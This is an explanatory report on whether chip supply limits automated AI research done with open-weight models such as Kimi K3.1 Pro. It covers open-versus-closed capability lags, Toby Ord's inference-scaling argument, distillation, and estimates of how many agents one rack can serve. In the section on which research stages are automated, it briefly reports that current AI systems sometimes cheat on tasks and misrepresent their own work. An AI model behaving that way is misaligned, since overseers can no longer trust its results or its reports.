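# Inference compute as the bottleneck on automated AI research with open-weight models

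## Open weights, running copies and automated AI research

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies. They are months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through services the developer controls. AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI. If that share keeps rising, someone may one day publish the weights of a model that can do AI research more or less by itself, and thousands of organizations could copy them. Running the model would be harder than copying it, because a large model needs specialized chips, and so do the experiments it proposes. Would a shortage of chips then keep automated AI research limited to a few organizations, even if thousands had the weights?

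### What a weight file gives its holder

A language model consists of numbers set by training, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's text. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 5.6 terabytes, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Compressed to four bits each, they still take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than any consumer graphics card can hold.

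Anyone may use, modify, fine-tune (train further) and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre, in *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists two conditions. A company that sells access to the model and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Neither condition prevents an organization from running the model for its own research.

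Open source requires more than open weights. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a developer must also provide the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and modify the system (Blaze Media, *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?*, 2026). Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe. Someone who has K3.1 Pro can therefore run and modify it but cannot retrace how Moonshot made it, which makes it harder to train a better successor.

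Inference is running a trained model, and inference compute is the computing capacity used for it. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. K3.1 Pro has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only part of the network, about 104 billion parameters. The other parameters still have to be in memory because the next token may use them. An agent, or copy, is one running instance of the model that works on a task in many steps, with tools such as a command line. An actor's fleet is all the agents it runs on research at the same time.

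*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release (whether a component is available) from access (whether somebody can put it to use). It calculates hardware costs for an older and much smaller model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At one byte per parameter, the model needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At about $25,000 apiece, the chips cost $200,000, not counting servers. At the original two bytes per parameter, and with the longest text the model accepts, the count rises to twelve chips. Part of the increase comes from the KV cache, the memory a model keeps of the text it has already read, which takes up about 123 gigabytes at that length. Full fine-tuning needs 3.25 terabytes of memory, four times the size of the two-byte weights. Modifying a model can thus cost much more than running it, although cheaper methods adjust only a small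 part of the weights, sometimes with a loss in performance.

Besides chips, running an open-weight model takes electricity, cooling, security, serving software, and engineers to set it all up and tune it. A holder of the weights can avoid much of this by renting machines in the cloud or buying tokens from a company that already serves the model. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for its own open-weight model, Ergo, according to *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (Anews, 2026). A renter still depends on chips that somebody else owns and can stop renting out.

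Open weights are much harder to take back than a closed model, because no government could withdraw weights that thousands of people have already copied. Chen (2026), in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, reports that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's closed Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 over security concerns.

Because chips differ in computing capacity, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the capacity of one H100. The unit usually measures arithmetic speed, not memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e because it has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but its 141 gigabytes of memory can hold three quarters more of a model.

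### Which parts of AI research the machines do

In automated AI research, AI systems do most of the work of choosing a question, writing the code to test it, running the experiment and judging the result, with little human help. The training runs and tests need their own chips, called experiment compute, which come from the same stock as the chips that run the AI agents doing the research.

Automation has gone furthest in coding. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, collects the companies' own reports. Anthropic reports that the AI share of its approved code rose from low single digits in early 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. OpenAI reports AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, including agents that run code to train, evaluate and secure future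 models. Google reports using AI in almost all its coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task".

Performance on whole tasks is more uneven. The best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. In some situations they also predict better than experts which research ideas will work. This is part of choosing a research question, but ranking existing ideas is easier than setting a research direction. Systems seem weakest at judging results. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work, so people have to step in, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

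Anthropic also reports that, across all stages, AI completed 26% of its research and development work autonomously in August 2026, with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. This is a third of the figure for code and probably the better measure of how much of the research AI now does. All these figures come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that models cannot yet create their successors without human involvement and understanding, but may be able to in the near future. UNN (2026), in *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, reports his statement and a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can carry out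 months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### The leading open-weight models and their lag

The companies' figures describe closed models used by their own developers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, so points convert only roughly into months.

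Raschka (2026) gives newer figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measuring each open-weight release's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had been released. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December and the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagships were between two and six months behind at launch (71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3), with no obvious trend.

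The lag in research ability may be longer than these averages. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private testers often use third-party hosts for open models, and poor hosting may lower those models' scores and exaggerate the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model.

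Moonshot's own test results for K3.1 Pro, which ITHome reprints, are also uneven. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, the model scores 65.7% against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On PostTrain Bench, where agents train a small language model further, it scores 36.5 against 44.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. PostTrain Bench is probably the closest of these tests to AI research. Raschka points out that closed developers may also have reached any given score privately before they released a model. Four months is a reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability, but six months or more seems a safer guess for research.

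K3.1 Pro and Ergo are the Chinese and American leaders in December 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, for which Blaze Media gives sizes, were among the leaders in the middle of the year. At half a byte per parameter and 80 gigabytes per H100, their weights alone take up the following:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | File at 4 bits | H100s to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 18 |
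| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 1.6 trillion | 0.8 TB | 10 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1.1 trillion | 0.55 TB | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 744 billion | 0.37 TB | 5 |

These counts are minimums that leave almost no room for the KV cache. At $25,000 a chip, the eighteen H100s for K3.1 Pro would cost $450,000, which many companies and universities could afford.

### A near-tie, and two questions about compute

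In a near-tie, several developers hold models of almost equal capability when automated AI research becomes possible. The leading closed developers are already close to one another. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). At the end of that month, only 26 points separated the first model from the tenth on Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). On a standard Elo scale, a gap of that size means that users prefer the higher-ranked model about 54% of the time. K3.1 Pro ranked 27th, 44 points behind the first model. These votes measure taste more than research skill, but they don't show one developer far ahead of the rest.

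An open-weight release at this level would extend the tie to everyone who downloads the weights. It is uncertain whether any developer would make such a release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how Meta championed open models and then backed away from them, and Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed. A developer can also limit what the released model can do. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro, and the published version solves 81% of the problems on one of Moonshot's internal tests, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version.

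Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's chips could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. If the weights were released, a university with one rack of chips could run the same model, but only at a tiny fraction of that scale.

In absolute terms, the question is which actors can run a useful fleet of agents at all. Suppose an actor has *C* chips, one agent takes up *c* chips on average (a small fraction of one chip when many agents share it), and *M* is the smallest number of agents that produces useful research. If all the chips run agents, the fleet has *N* = *C*/*c* agents, and it is useful if *C*/*c* ≥ *M*. Anything that lowers *c*, such as better serving software or a smaller model of the same ability, lets more actors run a useful fleet.

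In its relative form, the question is who can run a fleet large enough to keep pace with the leaders. A leader with *L* chips and the same model runs *L*/*c* agents, so the follower's fleet is *C*/*L* of the leader's, regardless of *c*. More efficient inference therefore doesn't increase the follower's share if the leader gets it too. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and Epoch AI also argues that a technique that helps both sides equally leaves such gaps unchanged. It adds that companies with more compute can use more of the best AIs for their own research, which could widen the capability gap even while the compute gap stays fixed.

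The ratio *C*/*L* compares the sizes of the fleets, not their research results. A tenth of the agents may make more than a tenth of the progress if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and experiments also use some of the chips on both sides. Whether the absolute or the relative form matters more depends on the actor's goals. A university that studies how models fail, or a company that adapts one to its products, doesn't need parity, only for the absolute form to come out in its favor. A state has to worry about the relative form if it fears that a rival could turn a modest lead in cyber operations into a decisive one.

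## The argument that chips matter more than weights

An actor can run fewer agents when each agent needs more chips. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, based an argument about open weights on this fact in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay for the research group Forethought in February 2025. Developers had begun to get better answers by having models write long chains of reasoning before answering. If further gains come from this method, every task will need additional compute for reasoning, and someone who has the weights but few chips can't do much with them.

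### From longer reasoning to fewer copies

Most of a model's training has traditionally been pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. From 2020 to 2024 developers improved their models mainly by increasing pre-training compute about fivefold a year. In late 2024 the press reported that still larger runs had disappointed several companies. Shortly before, OpenAI had announced o1, a model that scored higher on a hard mathematics test when it used more compute per question, which is called inference scaling. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Ord compares pre-training to an employee's schooling and inference to the time the employee gets for a job. A report that takes 1,000 minutes is usually better than one that takes ten, but the employer pays for those minutes on every report.

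The compute a model uses over its lifetime is roughly

total compute ≈ *WD* + *P* + *uWI*

where *W* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *P* the compute for later training stages, *u* the number of times people use the model and *I* the tokens per use. The developer pays the first two terms once. Whoever runs the weights pays the third. Ord's round figures for a model at the level of GPT-4 are a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer, so running the model overtakes pre-training after ten billion answers.

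Suppose a developer uses ten times as much compute for pre-training. The usual recipe splits the increase between parameters and data, about threefold each, so every later use of the model takes about three times as much compute. Getting the same improvement from inference instead would take 27 times as many tokens, by Ord's rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference counts for 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. Each use would then take eight or nine times as much compute as it would with the better-trained model, close to the factor of ten that Ord gives in the interview.

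Newer data roughly support this exchange rate. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with ten times as much compute reached with 111,300. The paper puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, although the two token counts differ only 14-fold.

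Ord then argues that this would reduce a new model's initial impact. Dario Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a model could run millions of copies of it once training ends. If the model needs 100 times as much inference to reach its full ability, the same chips can run only 1% as many. The first systems to match human workers would also cost more to run. Ord imagines one that costs $10,000 an hour instead of $1 because extra inference replaced a ten-thousandfold increase in pre-training. Hardly anyone would hire it, so the developer would not earn the profits that pay for more chips and more copies.

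Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. If training runs stop growing, that saving shrinks each year, because training a model of the same quality gets cheaper. At the scale at which people use leading models, inference would be most of the cost. Ord describes open weights under these conditions as "bring your own compute".

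This argument compares what the weights save with the total cost of using them. The weights may still be worth a lot to an actor that has chips but couldn't have trained the model. Ord considers whether a well-resourced actor might turn published weights into something much stronger, and answers tentatively that anyone with that much compute could have trained their own model. But training a leading model also takes data, experienced staff and many chips in one place, whereas inference can run at many sites, as Ord points out elsewhere in the essay. A state with scattered data centers could therefore probably run a much better model than it could train.

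### One set of chips at three token budgets

Take a set of chips that generates 100,000 tokens per second in total, a round number chosen only for the arithmetic. At the lowest setting the model needs 36,000 tokens for a task. One copy that finishes a task every hour therefore uses ten tokens per second, and the chips support 10,000 such copies. Now give the same weights 10 or 100 times the tokens per task:

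| Tokens per task | Copies that finish one task an hour | Hours per task if 10,000 copies keep running |
|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 360,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3,600,000 | 100 | 100 |

The last column keeps the number of copies the same but has each work more slowly, which Ord treats as more or less equivalent to running fewer copies. Either way, the chips complete 10,000 tasks an hour in the first row and 100 in the third. The real drop in throughput would probably be larger, because a longer chain of reasoning also needs more memory for its KV cache.

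In the third row, an actor with 1% of these chips falls from 100 copies to one, which is too few if useful research takes at least ten. An actor with 100 times these chips falls from a million copies to 10,000 and can still do the research. The ratio between the two fleets stays the same, but the minimum number of chips needed for useful research rises.

Multipliers of 10 and 100 are realistic. Longer tasks take more tokens, so the fair measure is cost per hour of the human work that the agent replaces. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) takes this measure from a chart by METR. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at the task length where it was cheapest and $13 an hour near the limit of what it could do. GPT-5's cost rose from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer's cost on the chart. Ord suspects that the prices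 for OpenAI's models were too high, but this would not change GPT-5's ninefold rise.

A fleet's owner can respond by giving easy tasks few tokens and saving long chains of reasoning for hard ones. Scaling up pre-training doesn't allow this, because a larger model uses more compute on every task. The developer can also concentrate inference on chosen tasks, on a much bigger scale. Ord's greatest worry about unequal access is that a company could put a million times the normal inference into a few important internal projects, which outsiders might never hear about.

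### The GovAI report and its "somewhat"

Ord (2025) restated the argument in October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In the report, scaling up inference at deployment would "somewhat" lower the importance of open-weight models and of securing closed ones, while the essay made the same claim without "somewhat". The report also changes the level at which pre-training might stall from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

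The main reason for caution is that some users need very few copies of a model. Somebody who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon may have only a handful of questions, and can use 100 times as many tokens on each. Inference scaling then raises the risk from open weights, because weaker models, some of them already public, can reach the necessary level. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) emphasizes this risk, arguing that inference scaling narrows the gap between open and closed models, and that malicious actors may turn to open ones and no longer need to get around a closed model's safeguards. This is compatible with Ord's main argument, which concerns large-scale use.

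Some research problems also need only a few copies of a model. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 open mathematics problems that gives each AI system $300 of inference per problem by default. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026), calls the result fantastic for $2,000, but notes that this leaves out failed attempts and the cost of developing the model. A small group might get a valuable algorithm as cheaply. Automated AI research as a whole needs more copies, because most of it is repeatedly writing code, running experiments and checking results. A fleet too small for this work could still solve an occasional hard problem.

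Ord writes that gains from extra tokens often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that pushing further takes substantial research. Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus among the models of every half-year examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. The benefit of extra tokens also depends on the weights. OpenAI released two open-weight gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, on the same day. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger one gained about five times as much from each additional token, though on another benchmark the smaller one gained more. For hard research tasks, a large stock of chips probably can't make up for a weak model. Chips and weights each limit what the other can do, so the argument that chips matter more holds best when everyone already has good weights.

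### Renting, and waiting for prices to fall

A university without its own chips could rent a hundred copies of an open-weight model from a hosting company for a week. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that cheap hosting replaces dependence on hardware with dependence on a platform, often a foreign one. This may be an advantage for governments. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that users who need a lot of inference may have to go to cloud providers, which could be required to check who their customers are. Hosting changes who can use a copy, but it doesn't change how many copies the world's chips can run at once. If thousands of organizations tried to rent a hundred copies each during a shortage, the price would rise until most of them gave up.

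The cost of a given capability also falls after release. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to one of Ord's later posts, estimates that it falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At that rate, a hundredfold penalty disappears in two to three years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* gives the example of the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, which included compressed versions that people can run on their own machines.

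Ord accepts that costs fall, and he expects new groups of users to gain access as they do, whereas a cheap model would have reached everyone on the day of release. But he thinks costs will stop falling at some point, perhaps while the systems are still too expensive for most tasks. Epoch AI expects models below a certain size to lack strong general abilities as agents, and warns that the small models behind much of the decline seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. *The Price of Progress* (2025) points out that reasoning models can be cheaper per token and still cost more per task, so prices per token are a poor guide to the decline in costs. A two-year wait for lower costs may be acceptable to an actor that only wants to do useful research, but one that wants to keep up with the leaders would be using an old model by then.

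### When training absorbs the reasoning

The long reasoning described so far happens at deployment, when somebody uses the model. Developers can also use inference during training by letting a model reason at length, keeping the good results, and training a model to produce them directly. This keeps the tokens per use low and, in the formula, moves compute from the third term to *P*, which the developer spends only once.

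Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its neural network estimated the best moves and the likely winner from a given position. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, using a search that ran the network thousands of times before choosing a move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had found, and the improved network guided the search in the next round. Ord calls the search step amplification and the training step distillation. After 40 days and about 1,160 rounds, the program with search had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

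Anyone with a copy of that network could have played at a professional level with almost no compute. If a language model went through the same process and its developer published the weights, Ord's conclusion about open weights would reverse. The weights would contain the results of an enormous amount of reasoning, and they would help people with few chips the most. Chips would still keep some of their value, since search added more than 2,000 rating points even to the final Go network.

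How far this can go with language models is uncertain. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord gives the literal procedure perhaps a 10% chance of working, but thinks there is a substantial chance that something similar works. In the GovAI report, he adds that the lack of visible success so far is a reason for caution. The method needs a reliable signal of what counts as a good result. Winning provides that signal in Go, as does passing tests in programming, but AI systems are still weak at judging research. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the preconditions are in place, including models that developers deliberately keep small and cheap to run, but can't tell from public data whether any company is running the loop.

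Simpler forms of distillation are already common, and some evidence indicates how much of the improvement they move into the weights. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model that it probably started from. At equal numbers of tokens, the extra training added between 4 and 9 percentage points on three benchmarks. Chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 15 to 45 points. Between 63% and 92% of the improvement therefore came from longer reasoning, which requires extra compute every time the model is used. This comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and two Epoch AI researchers working from the same data had earlier put the share at about half. Developers have since trained models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Sonnet 3.7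 and Sonnet 4.

A distilled model helps outsiders only if its developer releases it, and a company could keep its best one for internal research. A laboratory with the weights and a single rack of chips could run the model but would struggle to produce its successor in the same way, because each new round of amplification takes a great deal of inference and therefore many more chips.

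## How many agents a given set of chips can run

One rack of Nvidia's recent chips can run about 300 to 12,000 agents on the same open-weight model. The number depends mainly on how much text each agent works with and whether the chips must reprocess all of it at every step. Both figures follow from the method in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which combines a model's dimensions with the chips' published specifications and then corrects for real conditions.

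### Reading, writing and the KV cache

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel. For an agent, the input includes its instructions, the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. In the second, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

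Both stages use attention, a calculation that relates each token to the earlier ones. It uses two sets of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. Prefill stores these in the KV cache and decode adds to it, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

Two things can slow the chips down. One is their arithmetic speed, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The other is bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. AI chips carry special high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for this purpose. Because arithmetic and data movement can happen at the same time, Epoch AI counts only the slower one:

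time = max(computing time, data-moving time)

In prefill, the chips move the weights once and use them for thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic usually takes longer than moving the weights. In decode, the chips move the weights again for every token they generate. They use each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per token, so the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time.

Operators reduce this waste by batching, which means serving many requests at once. Each time the chips load the weights, they generate the next token for every request in the batch, which spreads that loading over many agents. But each request has its own KV cache, which the chips must also load, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data moved per agent.

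### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Epoch's example runs Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, on a GB200 NVL72 rack. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack links 72 Blackwell chips and has 13.4 terabytes of memory in total. Its theoretical peak is 720 quadrillion four-bit operations per second, with a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. Each request in the example has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

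For *B* requests with *S* input tokens each, the computing time for prefill is

*B* × *S* × (2*A* / *F*₄ + 2(*k* + *v*)*Lhn* / *F*₈)

where *A* is the number of parameters used per token, and *F*₄ and *F*₈ are the rack's speeds at four-bit and eight-bit precision. The second term is for attention: *k* and *v* are the lengths of a key and a value, *L* is the number of tokens to look back on, *h* is the number of attention heads (attention calculations that run side by side) and *n* is the number of layers in the network. The first term comes to 0.7 milliseconds per request, and attention raises the total to about 1 millisecond. Moving the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch, and writing each request's cache takes almost no time, so arithmetic sets the pace.

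In decode, the data-moving time for each step, in which every request gets one token, is

(500 GB + *B* × 0.3 GB) / 576 TB/s

because 8,500 tokens, the average length of the text during decode, take up about 0.3 gigabytes of KV cache. Over 1,000 steps, this comes to 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds. The arithmetic for all 1,000 tokens takes only about 0.3*B* milliseconds. Epoch's article gives 0.3*B* as the time for a single step and later uses 0.5*B* for the whole answer, but a recalculation from the model's dimensions supports 0.3*B* for the whole answer.

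Kimi's cache is small for a model of this size, about 35 kilobytes per token, because Moonshot's design compresses the keys and values. The compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention during decode, which is worthwhile when the arithmetic circuits would otherwise be idle.

Operators can also use the idle circuits to start reading the next requests while the current ones are still writing, a technique called chunked prefill. A full cycle then takes as long as the larger of the two totals:

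cycle time ≈ max(1.3*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds

The two sides are equal at about 1,090 requests, or at 870 with Epoch's higher figure for decode. A larger batch produces more tokens per second up to that point, after which the rack's output stays the same and each agent gets a smaller share.

### Correcting for real conditions

Chips rarely reach their advertised speeds. To find out how far they fall short, Epoch compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. The runs came from InferenceX, a public collection of inference tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The formulas best matched the tests with chips running at 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the effect of the time chips spend sending data to one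 another, which the formulas leave out.

The next table applies these corrections to the 8,000-token requests:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, on paper | Tokens per second, corrected | Corrected speed per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 127 | 127 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 12,400 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 730,000 | 105,000 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 770,000 | 407,000 | 41 |

When a rack serves a thousand requests at once instead of one, each request slows by less than a fifth and the rack's total output rises more than 800-fold. An actor with only a few agents therefore uses very little of a rack's capacity and would do better to share one with others.

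The table leaves out speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This roughly triples decode speed at a given batch size but doesn't help prefill. Epoch's full calculation includes it, along with some limits on how well reading and writing can overlap, and gives 400,000 tokens per second per rack, down from over 600,000 before the corrections.

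The 400,000 figure is uncertain. Without the corrections, the formulas overestimated the speed of the test runs fivefold on average, though the error was smaller at high throughput. Even the largest test runs of these models used far fewer chips than a full rack, so Epoch had to extrapolate.

### From tokens per second to agents

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks of GB200 chips and 21,000 racks of the newer GB300. Epoch estimates how many tokens per second all of them together could write with Kimi K2.6 at three input lengths. Dividing by 48,000 racks, and then by 35 tokens per second for each agent, gives the number of agents per rack:

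| Input tokens per request | All racks, tokens per second | One rack, tokens per second | Agents per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 420,000 | 12,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 3,600 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10,000 | 300 |

The input grows 16-fold from the first row to the last, but the number of agents falls 40-fold. In prefill, every token attends to all the tokens before it, so attention compute grows with the square of the input length. Generating 100,000 tokens per second takes a quarter of a rack with short inputs and almost ten racks with the longest ones.

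Epoch roughly estimates that 35 tokens per second is the slowest speed users find acceptable. An agent at that speed writes 126,000 tokens an hour, or around 95,000 words. A research agent working overnight has no user waiting for it, so its owner could run twice as many agents at half the speed and get about as much work done. Agent counts are therefore comparable only at the same speed, and total tokens per second is a safer measure of how much work the agents can do.

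### Reusing text and waiting for tools

Epoch treats every request as a single exchange, so the rack processes the full input from scratch each time. But a coding agent works over many turns, in which it opens a file, runs a test, reads the error message and changes a line, and the input to each turn includes all the earlier ones. If the operator keeps the KV cache between turns, only the new text needs prefill.

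Most of what AI agents read is text they have already processed. More than 85% of agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, come from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. A call-center consultancy's logs for September 2026 showed that 96% of its AI agents' input was earlier conversation.

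With reuse, the limit moves from arithmetic to memory. Suppose every agent has 128,000 tokens in its cache, which take up 4.5 gigabytes with Kimi K2.6. For each step, a GB200 rack has to move the 500 gigabytes of weights plus 4.5 gigabytes per agent. At the corrected bandwidth and delay, it can keep about 800 agents writing at 35 tokens per second each. If speculative decoding triples the speed, the number rises to about 3,000. Their caches would need 13.5 terabytes, but the rack has only 12.9 terabytes left after loading the weights, which is enough for about 2,900 agents.

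So reuse raises the estimate from 300 agents to between 800 and 2,900. These figures are slightly too high, because the rack also has to process the new text at each turn and needs some memory for other purposes. They also depend on the amount of text per agent. At 262,000 tokens each, the rack has room for only 1,400 caches.

*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) calls the same limit a "memory capacity wall". Chips that serve agents can run out of memory for more requests while most of their arithmetic speed and bandwidth goes unused. Someone who compared chips only by those two speeds would miss this limit.

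Agents also spend time waiting for tools. While an agent waits for a test to finish, it uses no bandwidth, but its cache stays in memory. If agents wait half the time, a rack with enough bandwidth for 800 agents to write at once can serve 1,600. But a rack whose memory is full at 2,900 agents can't take more unless the operator moves the caches of waiting agents to the server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and slower.

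AI research involves much longer waits, since a training run can last hours or days. During these waits, the operator can delete the cache and have the model reread the text later. At Epoch's rate, a rack handles about ten 128,000-token requests per second, so rereading a text of that length takes about a tenth of a second of the rack's time. An agent waiting for an experiment therefore needs almost no inference compute, although the experiment itself may use many chips.

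The newest open-weight models are larger than K2.6. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters per token, over three times as many as K2.6. If its attention took as much compute as K2.6's, a rack would run about 5,000 K3.1 Pro agents with 8,000-token inputs, compared with 12,000 K2.6 agents. Model size matters much less when the cached texts are long. K3.1 Pro's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, compared with 0.5 for K2.6, which would leave room for about 2,700 caches of the same size instead of 2,900. For large numbers of long-running agents, a model's cache per token can therefore matter more than its number of parameters.

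### Benchmarks that replay real agents

Two benchmarks now directly measure how many agents a system can serve. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes one that replays recorded sessions in which agents fixed problems in public code repositories. A session has up to 200 turns. Each request has between about 5,000 and 131,000 input tokens, with an average of 27,000, and most outputs are short commands or edits. Operators may use caching, speculative decoding and the other techniques they use in practice, as long as answer quality doesn't suffer.

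The test doubles the number of agents until the system becomes too slow, then narrows down the highest number it can sustain. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the least demanding target requires 20 tokens per second for at least three quarters of requests, and a first token within ten seconds for 95% of them. The most demanding target requires 180 tokens per second and a first token within three seconds. The test's main result is the number of agents per megawatt, which is useful where electricity is scarcer than chips. This figure counts only the power the chips draw, so a data center that also has to power its cooling, networking and ordinary processors will run fewer agents per megawatt than the benchmark shows.

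In the first results, from June 2026, Blackwell systems served far more agents than the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Full racks also outperformed single servers per chip and per megawatt. Some of Blackwell's lead may come from tuning. Nvidia supplied the software settings for the B300 and GB300, while Artificial Analysis prepared those for the H200 and AMD's MI355X. Artificial Analysis expects that the H200 and MI355X may have more room to improve. Settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro had been improving almost daily since the model's release.

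The benchmark's average input, 27,000 cached tokens, is a more typical case for the Kimi calculation. At that length, each agent needs just under a gigabyte of memory, and the same rack could keep about 3,800 agents writing at 35 tokens per second, even without speculative decoding. A few thousand agents per rack is therefore a reasonable estimate for coding on an efficient open-weight model, and several hundred is a cautious one for agents with very long histories. AA-AgentPerf doesn't yet measure the CPUs that run an agent's tools, which could also limit the number of agents when they compile and test a lot of code.

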